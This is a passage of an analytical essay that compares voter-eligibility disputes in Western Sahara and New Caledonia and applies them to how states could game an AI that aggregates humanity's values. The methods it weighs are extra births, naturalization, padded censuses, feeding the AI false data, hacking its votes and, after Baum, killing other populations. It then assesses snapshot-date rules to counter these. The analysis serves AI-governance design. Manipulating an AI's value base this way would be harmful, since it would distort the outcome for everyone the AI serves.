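MINURSO let Morocco and Polisario distribute and collect the application forms, except in Mauritania, and began interviewing applicants in August 1994. *The United Nations and Western Sahara* (Theofilopoulou, 2006), an account by an official who worked on the negotiations, says that Morocco submitted 181,000 applications, 100,000 of them from people living in Morocco itself. Polisario submitted 39,000, and MINURSO collected another 10,000 in Mauritania. Altogether, there were more than three applications for every name on the census.

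Morocco also had a reason to leave out Sahrawis who were likely to vote for independence. A member of the UN's identification commission told Human Rights Watch, "There is no way of knowing who may have been excluded." People could in theory apply directly to the UN, but Moroccan security forces routinely kept them away from its office in Laayoune, the territory's main city.

Each applicant had to appear before the commission in person, and staff took photographs and fingerprints. Two sheikhs, or tribal leaders, from the applicant's tribal group then testified about the applicant's identity, one from the Moroccan side and one from Polisario's. The commission devised this arrangement to reassure both sides, much as Nigeria's Census Board had paired local enumerators with inspectors from rival regions.

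In practice, the sheikhs mostly gave whatever testimony suited their side. This was especially hard on people who had left before 1974, because they were not on the census and needed a Polisario sheikh's support. According to the United Nations, in late 1995 Morocco rejected any attempt to accept only papers issued by the Spanish authorities, which many of these people presumably didn't have.

Some of Morocco's applicants were probably not Sahrawis. Commission members told Human Rights Watch that a large number had no documents linking them to the territory, did not know its tribes and had clearly memorized their answers. Moroccan officials drove applicants to the interviews in vans and sometimes confiscated their registration receipts afterward. Other people could have tried to vote with those receipts, although MINURSO's photographs and fingerprints should have exposed them.

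The worst dispute was over three tribal groupings that had very few members in the territory in 1974 but many in Morocco. Polisario refused to take part in identifying their members, and the UN suspended the whole process in May 1996. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, helped the two sides restart it the following year. They agreed not to present any applicants from the three groupings, but they did not have to stop people from coming on their own initiative. Theofilopoulou describes strong evidence that Morocco then transported these applicants.

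### Who got onto the list

The commission finished its interviews in December 1999. MINURSO's *History* gives these results:

| Applicants | Interviewed | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three disputed groupings | 51,220 | 2,130 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 147,249 | 84,251 | 57% |
| Total | 198,469 | 86,381 | 44% |

Theofilopoulou gives the total accepted as 86,386, a difference of five people. By either count, the voter list had about 17% more people than the 1974 census, although there had been more than three times as many applications as people in the census. Putting forward so many applicants does not seem to have gained Morocco much.

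The low acceptance rate could mean that almost nobody from the disputed groupings had a real connection to the territory, or that Polisario's sheikhs had refused to recognize some who did. Human Rights Watch had warned in 1995 that MINURSO did not plan to give rejected applicants reasons, which would make it hard to tell whether its decisions were fair.

The commission received 131,038 appeals. The United Nations' *Question of Western Sahara* (2001) says 115,645 were against exclusion from the list, while 15,393 challenged the inclusion of someone else. The commission had rejected about 112,000 people, so nearly all of them must have appealed. Most appellants named one or two witnesses and had little documentary evidence. Of the appeals concerning the three disputed groupings, three-quarters came from Morocco and fewer than 1% from the Tindouf camps, according to the United Nations' *Report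 of the Secretary-General on the situation concerning Western Sahara* (2000).

The list was also becoming outdated. It left out people who turned 18 after 1993, so a 24-year-old who had grown up in a refugee camp could not vote in 2000. Morocco and Polisario disputed even the size of this group, though it was defined only by age. Morocco estimated that it included about 30,000 Sahrawis, and Polisario said there were no more than 11,000.

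### Why nobody voted

Hearing the appeals would have meant going back to the same sheikhs, and the UN thought this could take even longer than the original interviews. The main problem, though, was that the UN needed both sides to cooperate, and each side cooperated when it expected to win.

Until 1996, Morocco wanted the process to continue because it hoped its large number of applicants would win it the referendum, while Polisario was more obstructive. The two sides switched positions once partial results showed how few of Morocco's applicants were being accepted as voters. In September 2000, Morocco offered to negotiate a settlement outside the referendum plan, complaining that the plan would exclude two-thirds of Sahrawis. Polisario, by then convinced it would win, refused to discuss anything except the plan.

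The UN had no way to enforce the result if the losing side rejected it. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali had told the Security Council in 1995 that he did not expect the referendum to take place. He hoped that finishing the list would show both sides where they stood and lead them to negotiate. His successor, Kofi Annan, conceded in 2001 that the UN had perhaps been too optimistic and kept trying for too long. The mission had cost about $420 million by then.

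Baker's last plan, in 2003, proposed a period of self-government followed by a referendum with a much broader electorate. Besides those on the UN's list, people who had lived in the territory continuously since the end of 1999 could have voted, including many Moroccan settlers. Polisario accepted the plan, but Morocco rejected it and refused to hold any referendum with independence as an option. By then, better evidence of who was Sahrawi probably would not have saved the vote.

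Morocco now proposes to give Western Sahara autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. Massoud (2026) reports in *UN begins shutting down Sahara region peacekeeping mission after 35 years* that the Security Council backed that proposal in a 2025 resolution. A year later, Russia and the United States vetoed each other's drafts for extending the UN peacekeeping mission, MINURSO, and the UN began closing it down, according to allAfrica's *UN Confirms Start of Process to Wind Up Western Sahara Mission* (2026).

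António Guterres, the current Secretary-General, said that closing the mission did not take away the Sahrawis' "inalienable right to self-determination" (allAfrica, *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends*, 2026). Polisario was still willing to negotiate in November 2026 but considered the autonomy plan a failure, according to *El Frente POLISARIO, dispuesto a negociar con Marruecos* (2026), an article on the pro-Sahrawi campaign site No te olvides del Sahara Occidental. The voter list remains unused, and the youngest people on it are now in their fifties.

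### New Caledonia's restricted rolls

France annexed New Caledonia, a group of islands in the South Pacific, in 1853. The Kanak, its indigenous people, were about 41% of the population in 2019, immigration having made them a minority. In 1972, the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote to a colleague that mass immigration of French citizens could head off the danger of indigenous nationalism by improving the numerical balance between communities. A boom in nickel mining was also attracting workers, so nobody can say how many immigrants came because of Messmer's policy.

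Fighting between supporters and opponents of independence in New Caledonia killed dozens of people in the 1980s. Under the Nouméa Accord of 1998, France promised to transfer powers to the territory and hold up to three votes on independence. The accord restricted who could vote on independence and who could elect the provincial assemblies, which supply the members of the territory's Congress. All French citizens living there could still vote in French national elections and for their local councils.

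To vote on independence, residents without another qualifying connection needed to have lived in New Caledonia for 20 years by the end of 2014, which meant arriving by the end of 1994. The rule for provincial elections was looser. People already in the territory by November 1998 could vote once they had lived there for ten years, but the two sides disagreed about whether the rule also covered people who came later.

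In 1999, France's Constitutional Council decided that people who arrived after the 1998 date could also vote in provincial elections after ten years. On that reading, a teacher who arrived in January 1999 would have got a provincial vote in 2009. Independence parties objected that they had not agreed to this. In 2007, the French parliament amended the constitution to limit the provincial roll to people who were there by the 1998 date and their descendants who met the conditions. Under the amendment, the teacher would never get a provincial vote, no matter how long they stayed.

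In 1999, the restriction excluded about 8,300 people, or 7.5% of the French citizens registered to vote in New Caledonia. By 2023, it excluded about 42,600, or 19.3%. Some of them had been born in the territory to parents who arrived too late to qualify.

### Two close votes and a boycott

In New Caledonia's independence referendums, which used a restricted electoral roll, 56.7% of voters chose to stay in France in 2018 and 53.3% in 2020. The margin in 2020 was just under 10,000 votes.

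Tens of thousands of people on the general roll could not vote, and most probably opposed independence. If another 30,000 people had voted in 2020, nine in ten of them to remain French, the vote for France would have been about 59%. The restriction did not change who won, but it made the result close enough for independence parties to think they could win the next vote.

The main independence parties boycotted the December 2021 vote because France would not postpone it while Kanak families were mourning people who had died of Covid-19. Turnout fell from 86% to 44%, and 96.5% of those who voted rejected independence. Opponents of independence said the question was settled, but the main independence parties did not accept the result.

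### Reopening the roll

After the three votes, President Emmanuel Macron's government tried to open the provincial roll to more residents. A constitutional amendment would have admitted anyone who was born in New Caledonia or had lived there for ten years, adding about 25,000 people, or roughly 14%, to the roll. In the Congress elected in 2019, independence parties held 26 of the 54 seats, so even a small shift could have made it much harder for them to lead the territory's government.

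Riots broke out on 13 May 2024 while the National Assembly in Paris was debating the amendment, which it passed the next night. Fourteen people died, including two gendarmes, and rioters burned shops, factories and schools. The damage came to more than €2 billion. The amendment started the riots, but young Kanak were also angry about poverty and inequality. Macron suspended the amendment in June, and a new government abandoned it in October.

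French and New Caledonian leaders signed another deal at Bougival, near Paris, in July 2025. It would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within France, with its own nationality and wider powers, and opened the roll to long-term residents. The FLNKS, the main independence coalition, rejected it within weeks. A supplementary agreement in January 2026, the Élysée-Oudinot accord, did not win the coalition over. *New Caledonia’s Election to Set the Stage for New Talks With France* (Wilson, 2026) explains that by June the latest deal had failed and the territory was about to elect the people who would negotiate the next one.

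Parliament made one smaller change in time for that election, opening the provincial roll to people born in New Caledonia on 20 May 2026. The Constitutional Council approved the law eight days later, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). Officials automatically registered those already on the general roll, as the same outlet's *Inscription automatique des natifs calédoniens sur la LESP* describes.

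This added 10,519 people to the roll, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026). If the number of excluded people had otherwise stayed the same since 2023, about 32,000 would still be excluded. The true number may be lower, because many residents left after the riots.

Talks on a broader settlement have stopped. In September, the UPM, a more moderate independence party, considered the Bougival deal over but wanted to keep parts of it, such as the separate nationality (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027*, 2026). The FLNKS still opposed both agreements in November (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, *Le FLNKS soutient Jean-Luc Mélenchon et prépare sa réorganisation*, 2026).

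Later that month, Naïma Moutchou, France's overseas minister, said she would respect the New Caledonian parties' choice not to resume negotiations before Macron's term ends in 2027. She added that some legal changes could happen in the meantime, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Malgré la suspension des discussions, l’État dit refuser "le statu quo"* (2026).

### The protected and the excluded

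Both restrictions exist because a government that controls a territory can otherwise win a vote by moving people in. Messmer had proposed doing this, and many Kanak had not been allowed to vote until the 1950s. If newcomers outnumber the Kanak and keep New Caledonia in France, the Kanak have no other country where they could govern themselves, while a mainland French family can go back to a country where most people share its language and nationality. Sahrawi refugees have an even stronger case, since they lost their homes in a war and have spent fifty years in camps while other people settled in the territory they left.

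The people kept off the rolls also have a serious case. Most came for a job or a marriage and had no part in any plan to outnumber anyone. In New Caledonia, they pay taxes set by a Congress they can't elect, and independence could cost them their French citizenship or their livelihood. Someone born there in 2000 to parents who arrived in 1999 may have no other home either, and could not vote in a provincial election until 2026. Moroccan families in Western Sahara now have grandchildren born there, and the 1991 criteria would still exclude most of them.

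In 2005, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the ten-year residence rule for New Caledonia's provincial elections because of the territory's history and because the arrangement was transitional. A 2007 amendment then made the exclusion permanent for later arrivals, and it is much harder to call a restriction transitional after a quarter of a century. The case for a restricted roll seems strongest for a vote on independence, which may be impossible to reverse, and weaker for elections to the bodies that run schools and set taxes year after year.

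### Different weak points

In both places, the past date stopped most newcomers from voting. A Moroccan who moved to Laayoune in 1985 could not get onto the UN's voter list just by living there, and a mainland French citizen who reached New Caledonia in 1999 has never been able to vote on its independence.

New Caledonia had much better evidence of who belonged than Western Sahara did. France had kept civil registers and electoral rolls there for decades, so in 2026 officials could identify and register more than 10,000 people within weeks after the law passed. In Western Sahara, MINURSO spent more than five years interviewing fewer than 200,000 people, and nearly everyone it turned down disputed the decision. Its criteria depended on where nomadic families had lived decades earlier, and on witnesses who wanted their own side to win. With a retroactive date for an AI's extrapolation base,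 eligibility would be easier to prove if people only had to show that they had been alive on that date.

New Caledonia's roll was based on good records, but it did not stay acceptable to both sides. It helped keep the peace for about 25 years, while independence parties could still hope to win a vote and their opponents could expect the process to end. The accord kept its institutions in force until a new arrangement replaced them, but set no deadline for agreeing on one. Independence parties could therefore keep the restricted roll by refusing every new deal, and the excluded residents could change it only by persuading the French parliament to override those parties.

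## What each method would gain in a count of all humanity

France tried to add 25,000 people to New Caledonia's provincial roll, which would have enlarged it by 14%. The same 25,000 would make up 0.0003% of a count of 8.2 billion people. A medium-sized country would need more than eight million extra people to raise its share of humanity by 0.1 percentage points.

### A state of 100 million

A hypothetical state of 100 million people, about as many as Vietnam has, would have a weight share of 1.22%. In this example it has a million births a year, a rate close to America's, and about as many deaths, so its population normally stays level.

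The table applies the weight-share formula, k(1 − s)/(N + k), to births. For one million extra births, the gain is 1 million × 0.988 divided by 8,201 million, or 0.012 percentage points. All gains are in percentage points and assume that no other population changes. For invented people, the per-person column assumes that the AI examines actual minds, and the state-block column assumes that it trusts official totals.

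| Method | People added | Gain, per-person weighting | Gain, state-block weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% more births for ten years | 650,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| One million extra births | 1 million | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Doubled births for three years | 3 million | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Doubled births for ten years | 10 million | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Naturalizing foreigners | 10 million | 0 | 0.122 |
| Inventing people | 10 million | 0 | 0.120 |

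The first row uses the rise in births that followed Australia's Baby Bonus, which is a more realistic target than doubling births. Romania almost doubled its births for one year, but no government is known to have kept them doubled for ten years.

A larger country could gain more. If a state of 1.4 billion people with the same birth rate doubled its births for ten years, its share would rise by about 1.4 percentage points. It would also have to support 140 million extra children.

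Much of the gain might only make up for growth elsewhere. If the rest of humanity grew by 0.8% a year, close to its recent pace, the state of 100 million people would fall from 1.22% to 1.13% of the total in ten years without any extra births. With doubled births, it would finish at 1.24%, about a tenth more than without them but only slightly more than it started with.

Even under a rule that gave everything to a bare majority, ten million extra supporters would rarely change the result. They would matter only if the original supporters numbered between about 4.095 and 4.1 billion. If support were equally likely to fall anywhere from 40% to 60% of humanity, the chance of that would be about 0.3%. A government might still pay a great deal of money for a 0.3% chance of deciding humanity's future.

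Killing people who hold other values could also change the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines a world of two countries, one of which builds an AI to follow the values of everyone alive. The other country then kills everyone in the first, so the AI follows the values of the killers. In a world with many countries, a small one would gain little this way. To match the gain from ten million births, the state of 100 million would have to kill about 736 million outsiders. Baum also warns that an attacker could misjudge the consequences, for example by starting a nuclear winter that harmed its own people.

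### Foreigners and invented people

A state that naturalized ten million foreigners would gain nothing under per-person weighting, which already counts them. Under state-block weighting, it would gain slightly more than it would from ten million births, because other states would lose the people it acquired.

Ten million is a tenth of the state's population, so reaching that number would take a very large program. But Lebanon's 1994 naturalization decree and the later additions to it covered roughly 6% of its citizens, and the government signed the decree in a day. A state with many foreign residents, or with a diaspora like Lebanon's, might find enough candidates.

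Inventing people should fail if the AI models each actual mind, but the AI would still need some source of information about who exists. Baum points out that people could feed it false information about who has standing and what those people value. They could also hack the system to add or remove votes.

If the AI closely studied a thousand people from each country and weighted the results by official population, a state that falsely reported 110 million people would gain 0.12 points, even though every mind the AI studied was real. The invented citizens would in effect share the values of the real citizens in the sample, because the AI would be giving those citizens extra weight. A government that added ten million babies instead would be much less sure of their values.

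Padding the count can also add more people than any plausible baby boom. If demographers' estimates are right, Nigeria's official total in 1963 was about a fifth too high. The same exaggeration by the state of 100 million would add 20 million people to its count and raise its share by 0.24 percentage points, twice the gain from ten years of doubled births.

An AI working from estimates might have trouble noticing this. In Yudkowsky's example, an approximate extrapolation gives a 99% probability that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. A false quarter of a point would be small compared with that four-point range but would still shift the estimate in the cheating state's direction.

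### A race that leaves every share unchanged

If every state increased its population by 10%, the state of 100 million would have 110 million people in a world of 9.02 billion. Its share would still be 1.22%, and no state would have gained influence. Humanity would have 820 million more people to feed, house and educate.

At the Australian bonus's cost of about A$50,000 per extra birth, governments would have spent A$41 trillion. Poorer countries could probably pay less per birth, but the A$41 trillion doesn't include the much larger cost of raising the children. If the AI were dividing wealth equally, each person's share would also be 9% smaller.

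Each state would still do better by growing, whatever the others did. This state's share would fall to 1.11% if everyone else grew by 10% and it did not, and would rise to 1.34% if it alone grew by 10%.

The economists de la Croix and Dottori (2008) model a similar race in *Easter Island's collapse*. Two clans bargain over how to share an island's harvest and can go to war if they don't agree. The larger clan is more likely to win a war, so it can bargain for more food. Each clan chooses how many children to have with this in mind, and its best choice depends on how many the other clan has. The resulting race can exhaust the island's resources and destroy the whole society.

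In the model, collapse is more likely when clans lose little by going to war, when extra fighters greatly improve a clan's chance of winning, and when additional workers still produce a lot. The second condition has a close equivalent in a headcount for an AI, where states have more reason to race if a small change in population can greatly change what the AI does.

The model is more useful as theory than as history. Live Science's *Easter Island's population never collapsed* reports on a study of DNA from 15 islanders that found no sign the population had destroyed itself before Europeans arrived. Even if the study is right, two clans bargaining over food could still have an incentive to outgrow each other.

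A race among today's countries would probably be milder. A clan that makes up half of an island's population can noticeably change the balance with a few large families, while most governments would have to double births for years to gain a tenth of a percentage point. The risk would be greater if humanity had already divided into two or three large alliances that could each coordinate their members' birth policies.

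### Would the children hold the right values?

Under per-person weighting, unlike state-block weighting, an extra child helps the government only if the child's own extrapolated wishes support what the government wants.

What an infant would come to want depends on the upbringing the AI imagines for it. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity might require very young minds to grow up before choosing their own direction, much as a six-year-old would first have to become an 18-year-old. He also doesn't want the AI to model people deciding alone in a "padded cell", so the imagined upbringing would include other people's influence.

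Infants might also count for less than adults in practice. Yudkowsky calls the unpredictability of a person's extrapolated wishes "spread", and an infant, who has made almost no decisions, would presumably have a lot of it. He suggested that spread should weaken people's influence, especially when they want to make something happen rather than prevent it, but he was unsure whether the first version of the AI should include these rules.

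If the AI instead assumed an ordinary upbringing by the child's own parents, research on families would give some idea of the result. The figures for religion look encouraging for a sponsor. Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion*, which draws on surveys from 117 countries and territories, found that 91% of adults aged 18 to 54 still had the religion they were raised in, or still had none if raised without one. The rate was 99% for Muslims and Hindus, 93% for people raised without a religion, 83% for Christians and 78% for Buddhists.

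The differences between countries are much larger. In Pew Research Center's *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions*, half of adults in South Korea had left their childhood religion, compared with 36% in the Netherlands and 5% or fewer in India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand. Baum cites Israel's policy on births, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, as an example of how governments influence who will exist. On these figures, such a policy would mostly add people who keep the religion they were raised in, but that doesn't mean they would agree about how an AI should treat the world.

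These surveys count only changes between broad groups, so a Catholic who becomes a Protestant isn't counted as switching. A government sponsoring births would probably want something narrower than "Christian" or "Buddhist". The law may also keep some people from switching. Algeria, Brunei, Egypt and Malaysia penalize citizens who leave Islam for another religion. Someone who stays for fear of punishment might well leave in an extrapolation where nobody could punish them.

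Political loyalties seem less durable, at least in the United States, although they look strong among teenagers. In a 2019 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children*, 81% of Republican parents had a Republican teenager, and 89% of Democratic parents had a Democratic one. Parents and teenagers were about as likely to share a religion. But in a separate survey, only 62% of adults raised Catholic were still Catholic, and 79% of those raised Protestant were still Protestant.

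Trying harder to pass on their beliefs may not help parents much. Pew found that 70% of white evangelical parents thought it very important for their children to share their religious beliefs, compared with 8% of parents with no religion. Yet 80% of evangelical parents of all races had evangelical teenagers, while 86% of parents with no religion had teenagers with none.

Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, studied older children and found much less agreement about politics. One of their samples had 2,048 American mother-child pairs, and most of the children were young adults. In that sample, 49% of the children knew their mother's party leaning and shared it. Another 20% adopted a leaning that they wrongly thought she had, and 18% knew her leaning but rejected it. The remaining 13% got her leaning wrong and rejected the one they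 thought she had, so some of them may have agreed with her by accident.

Age probably explains part of the difference from Pew's results, since Pew surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17. Ojeda and Hatemi also treated independents as a separate group, which gave parents and children another way to disagree. The older children are probably the better guide for a sponsor, because an AI would try to work out what people want after they have thought for themselves.

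Ojeda and Hatemi also found that children who felt supported by their parents were more likely to adopt what they believed to be their parents' politics. Children in Romania's orphanages, or those whom rich men leave to nannies, might therefore be less likely than average to take on their sponsor's values. A government could try to make up for this through schools and propaganda, but it would then be relying on persuasion rather than on the number of births.

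### Discounting the gain

A simple way to include all this uncertainty is to multiply the added share by the chance that an added person's extrapolated wishes match the sponsor's:

expected gain = added share × q,

where q is the chance of a match.

Suppose the state of 100 million people doubles its births for ten years, which adds 0.120 percentage points to its share. If 80% of the children would grow up to share the government's view of a good society, and half of those would still hold it after learning more and reflecting, then q is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The expected gain is 0.120 × 0.4, or 0.048 percentage points. The 80% is close to what Pew found for American teenagers, so it may be too high for adults. The half is a guess, because nobody has observed how extrapolation would change a person's values.

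Four million foreigners who converted to the government's view and kept it on reflection would have about the same effect as these ten million births, and nobody would have to raise the converts.

The calculation assumes that the state's existing citizens hold the government's view at the same 40% rate, and that nobody abroad holds it. More generally, let p be the fraction of humanity that would already hold the view on reflection. Adding k people changes support for it by

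k(q − p)/(N + k).

If 5% of humanity would hold the view anyway, the ten million births raise support by 0.043 percentage points. If 40% would, the births don't change support, because the children are no more likely to agree than anyone else. If more than 40% would, the births lower support.

It matters here whether reflection makes people agree. Yudkowsky expected some disagreements to fade as people learned facts, found better solutions to problems and discounted impulses they didn't want to have. He also thought that hostile wishes, such as those of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other, tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add together.

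A government confident that its values were right, and that reflection would lead people to them, would therefore have no reason to pay for more children, even if nearly all of those children would share its values. The incentive would be strongest for a government that expected its own people to keep its values after reflection but did not expect anyone else to adopt them.

Pew's survey of 36 countries provides weak evidence about how learning might change inherited beliefs. In 12 of the countries, people with more education were more likely to have left their childhood religion. In the Netherlands, for example, 42% of more educated adults had switched, compared with 29% of the less educated. But education made little difference in most of the countries. Going to university also changes people's friends, income and surroundings, so it is a poor substitute for the kind of reflection Yudkowsky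 had in mind.

### How many births would fit before the date?

If the state announced a very generous payment for babies in January 2027, the first children conceived because of it would be born around October. If births doubled at once, every month from then until the snapshot date would add about 83,000 extra children.

Nobody knows when an AI will be able to extrapolate anyone's wishes, so it helps to compare an early snapshot date with a later one.

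If the date fell at the end of 2030, the state would have about 3.25 million extra children and gain 0.039 points. None of them would be much older than three, so their values would depend almost entirely on the upbringing the AI imagined for them. If the date fell at the end of 2040, the state would have about 13 million extra children and gain 0.16 points. The oldest would be 13, the youngest age in Pew's survey of teenagers and their parents.

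The snapshot date might also fall long before the first very capable AI, or long enough after it to allow a whole generation of extra births. A government that didn't know which to expect would have to start paying for children long before it could tell whether they would count.

Digital minds would remove these biological limits if the rule counted them as people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a human baby takes nine months to make, while someone with enough hardware could copy a fully developed digital mind almost immediately. The sponsor could choose a mind that already held the values it wanted to promote, so q would be close to 1. Eight billion copies would give the state of 100 million half the total weight. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once people can mass-produce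 minds that reliably support any cause, societies will have to either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

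## Rules that reduce the gain from adding people

An agreement about an AI could reduce the gain from adding people without regulating birth rates, either through the snapshot date or through the weights it gives to people and states. Development banks and US fishery regulators already use cutoff dates to stop people from rushing to qualify for something valuable, and their experience shows some of the problems with this approach.

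### Settlers and fishing boats

A government that borrows from the World Bank to build a dam has to help the people it displaces, including those with no legal right to the land. That attracts settlers who come only for the money. The World Bank's *ESS5* (2018) therefore requires the government to take a census of the site and announce a cut-off date. People who move in afterward get nothing, and the government has to post signs warning that it may remove them. It also doesn't pay for houses and orchards added after the date, unless the owner needed them to make a living while waiting to move.

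Herders who use the land for only part of the year can still claim if they were away during the census. If more than about three years pass before people move, the World Bank advises a new census, because children will have grown up and started households. The Asian Development Bank's cut-off dates also expire, according to Development Asia (2026).

American fishery regulators use a similar rule, called a control date. Boats catching whiting off the Pacific coast used to share one yearly limit, so they raced to catch as much as possible before the season closed. In 2003, regulators began planning to give each permit its own quota based on past catches. Owners who heard about the plan would have had a reason to fish even harder. According to *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (2016), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, regulators tried to prevent this by naming 6 November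 2003 as the control date and warning that later catches might not count.

### A date known in advance

A future snapshot date is probably the easiest rule to accept. If the AI does its calculation on that day, the base includes everyone alive and nobody who has died. But every way of adding people still works until then, and a long wait gives governments time to raise births. The people governments use to raise the numbers are the most likely to suffer, as Romania's women and the children in its orphanages did.

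Giving governments shorter notice of the date would reduce how many people they could add. Extra births would begin about nine months after a government announced a payment for them, or about six months after it banned abortion, so a date less than six months away would leave little time for either policy to work. Governments could still schedule deliveries early, naturalize foreigners or invent people.

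### A date that takes effect at once

In the Federal Register (2023), regulators set a control date of 1 August, the day the notice appeared, for boats catching groundfish in pots off Alaska. An immediate date leaves people no time to prepare unless they hear rumors of it beforehand. Governments would probably negotiate over an AI for years, and a delegation that expected an immediate date could tell its government to start adding people early.

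Regulators can also set the control date shortly before they announce it. The whiting notice appeared in January 2004, two months after the date it named. People can still backdate paperwork, however. National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Caribbean, Gulf of Mexico, and South Atlantic* (2024) describes a control date of 8 December 2023 for charter boats, with an earlier deadline of 5 December for reporting catches. Over half the boats had reports missing, and the earlier deadline was meant to avoid a rush of late reports from owners who had heard about the control date.

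Officials could record a baby born a week too late as a week older. To prevent this, negotiators might accept only birth records that existed before the announcement. That would hurt honest families in countries where many births go unregistered for years, unless the AI could establish ages another way.

### Ten years of births and deaths

A cutoff date set at the present becomes retroactive if the AI does its calculation much later. UN population figures show how much difference a ten-year delay would make.

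Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* gives 7.470 billion people in 2015 and 8.232 billion in 2025. According to *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, 1.321 billion of those alive in 2025 were under ten. A count in July 2025 that used a date in July 2015 would leave out all of these children, about 16% of living people. The remaining 6.911 billion were alive on both dates, so the number who had died in between was

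7.470 − 6.911 ≈ 0.56 billion.

If the AI included those 560 million people, they would make up 7.5% of the base.

Setting the date fifteen years in the past would exclude a larger share of people in countries with younger populations. *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives the proportion of people under 15 as 45.8% in Niger, 23.8% in India and 11.0% in Japan. If the AI counted only people who were alive on that date and still are, Japan's share of the total weight would be about a sixth higher than in a count of everyone alive now, and Niger's would be more than a quarter lower.

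The whiting quotas had a similar problem with inactive permits. *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (2013), a decision of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, reports that about 10% of the quota for boats delivering to shore went to permits that had landed no whiting there after 2003. Unlike people who have died, most of the owners were still active, fishing with other permits or in other fisheries. Regulators found that only 1.3% of the quota went to owners who seemed to have stopped fishing altogether.

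### Extrapolating the dead

Someone who died in 2024 might have left twenty years of messages for an AI to work from. A farmer who rarely wrote anything would have left much less, and a baby almost nothing.

The AI could fill the gaps from what it knew about relatives and neighbors. That might preserve a group's overall share quite well, but it would tend to erase the views of people who privately disagreed with their community and give their weight to the people around them. A government could also forge or destroy records to make its dead citizens look more loyal.

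If the AI left out the dead, groups could gain by outliving others. Suppose a state had 100 million people in 2015 and would normally lose 7.5% of them in ten years, like the world as a whole. By halving those deaths, it would raise its share of the survivors by about 0.05 percentage points, more than it would gain by doubling births for three years before a future date. The rule would have the welcome effect of encouraging better medicine, but it would also reward a government for letting its opponents die or for killing people abroad.

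The AI could divide a dead person's weight among the surviving members of the same group, so that deaths wouldn't change the group's share. The groups would have to be large, because relatives who stood to inherit a person's influence would have a motive to kill that person.

### Would others protect those left out?

Animals would have to rely on the people who care about them. Arbital argues that even a small minority of such people should be enough to protect animals if most people would gain little from hurting them.

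Children under ten would have much broader support than that, because all their parents were alive ten years earlier and most would still be alive to take part. The children would probably be safe from neglect or cruelty, but nobody would represent them on matters where they would grow up to disagree with their parents. For example, a girl whose parents wanted her to obey her husband would have to rely on strangers who thought differently.

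Protection through others also has a drawback, because parents might have to use some of their influence to protect their children, leaving less for everything else. This would be hardest on families and countries with many children.

The people in the base could decide to give the children full weight, as Arbital suggests they could do for the dead. But if governments expected that decision, they would again have a reason to raise births. A government might reasonably guess that most people, on reflection, would not want to exclude a billion children. To remove this incentive, the people in the base would have to admit the children without raising the total weight of the children's group, for example by having the children share the group's existing weight.

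### Drawing the date by lot

Suppose officials agree to wait ten years and then pick the snapshot date at random from that period. The hypothetical state of 100 million people doubles its births throughout. A child's chance of being counted would fall from almost certain for those born in the first month to almost zero for those born in the last. On average, half of the ten million extra children would count, so the state's expected gain would fall from 0.120 to 0.060 percentage points.

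A lottery for the date works better against last-minute tricks. Delivering one group of babies two weeks early would matter only if the date drawn fell within those two weeks, a chance of about 1 in 260. The lottery does little to prevent padding if governments report their populations after the draw, since they would know which day's count to exaggerate. To prevent this, they would have to submit a population count every year, before anyone knew which one would be used.

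Drawing the date at random from days already past would remove the incentive to add people. It would also stop negotiators from choosing the past date that suited them best, though they would still argue about which years to include. Every version of this lottery leaves some people out by luck, and it works only if everyone trusts the draw.

### Shares from an old projection

Negotiators could instead fix each country's share of influence at the share of world population that demographers had already projected for it. Everyone alive would count, but each country's citizens would divide its share equally. Ten million extra births in the state of 100 million would reduce each citizen's influence by 9% and add nothing to the state's share.

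Using a population projection would answer fast-growing countries' objection that an old headcount ignores growth they expected anyway. If the projection dated from before anyone proposed the rule, governments would have had no reason to influence it to gain more say over an AI's values. The United Nations still lists its 2024 projections as the current edition, so suitable figures already exist.

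But projections can be badly wrong. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports that demographers now expect 700 million fewer people in 2100 than they did a decade earlier. Birth rates have fallen further below expectations in some countries than in others, so the errors affect each country's share as well as the total. A projection can also carry forward an inflated census, as Nigeria's projections did after 1963.

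Fixed shares would also create conflicts inside countries. Each immigrant would dilute the influence of existing citizens, who might become less willing to accept refugees. A party could still gain a larger part of its country's share by adding its own supporters, as in Lebanon, or by stripping opponents of citizenship.

The table compares the rules, assuming that the AI does its calculation ten years after the agreement and that the state of 100 million people doubles its births throughout those ten years. The last column uses rounded UN figures for people under ten and under twenty.

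| Snapshot date or rule | Extra children who count | Gain in share (percentage points) | Living people left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the ten years | 10 million | 0.120 | None |
| Day of the agreement | None | 0 | 1.3 billion |
| Ten years before the agreement | None | 0 | 2.6 billion |
| Random day in the ten years | 5 million on average | 0.060 on average | 650 million on average |
| Projected shares | 10 million | 0 | None |

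Projected shares look best in the table, but unlike CEV as Yudkowsky describes it, they require every person to belong to exactly one country and countries to agree on who belongs to which.

### Will the date hold?

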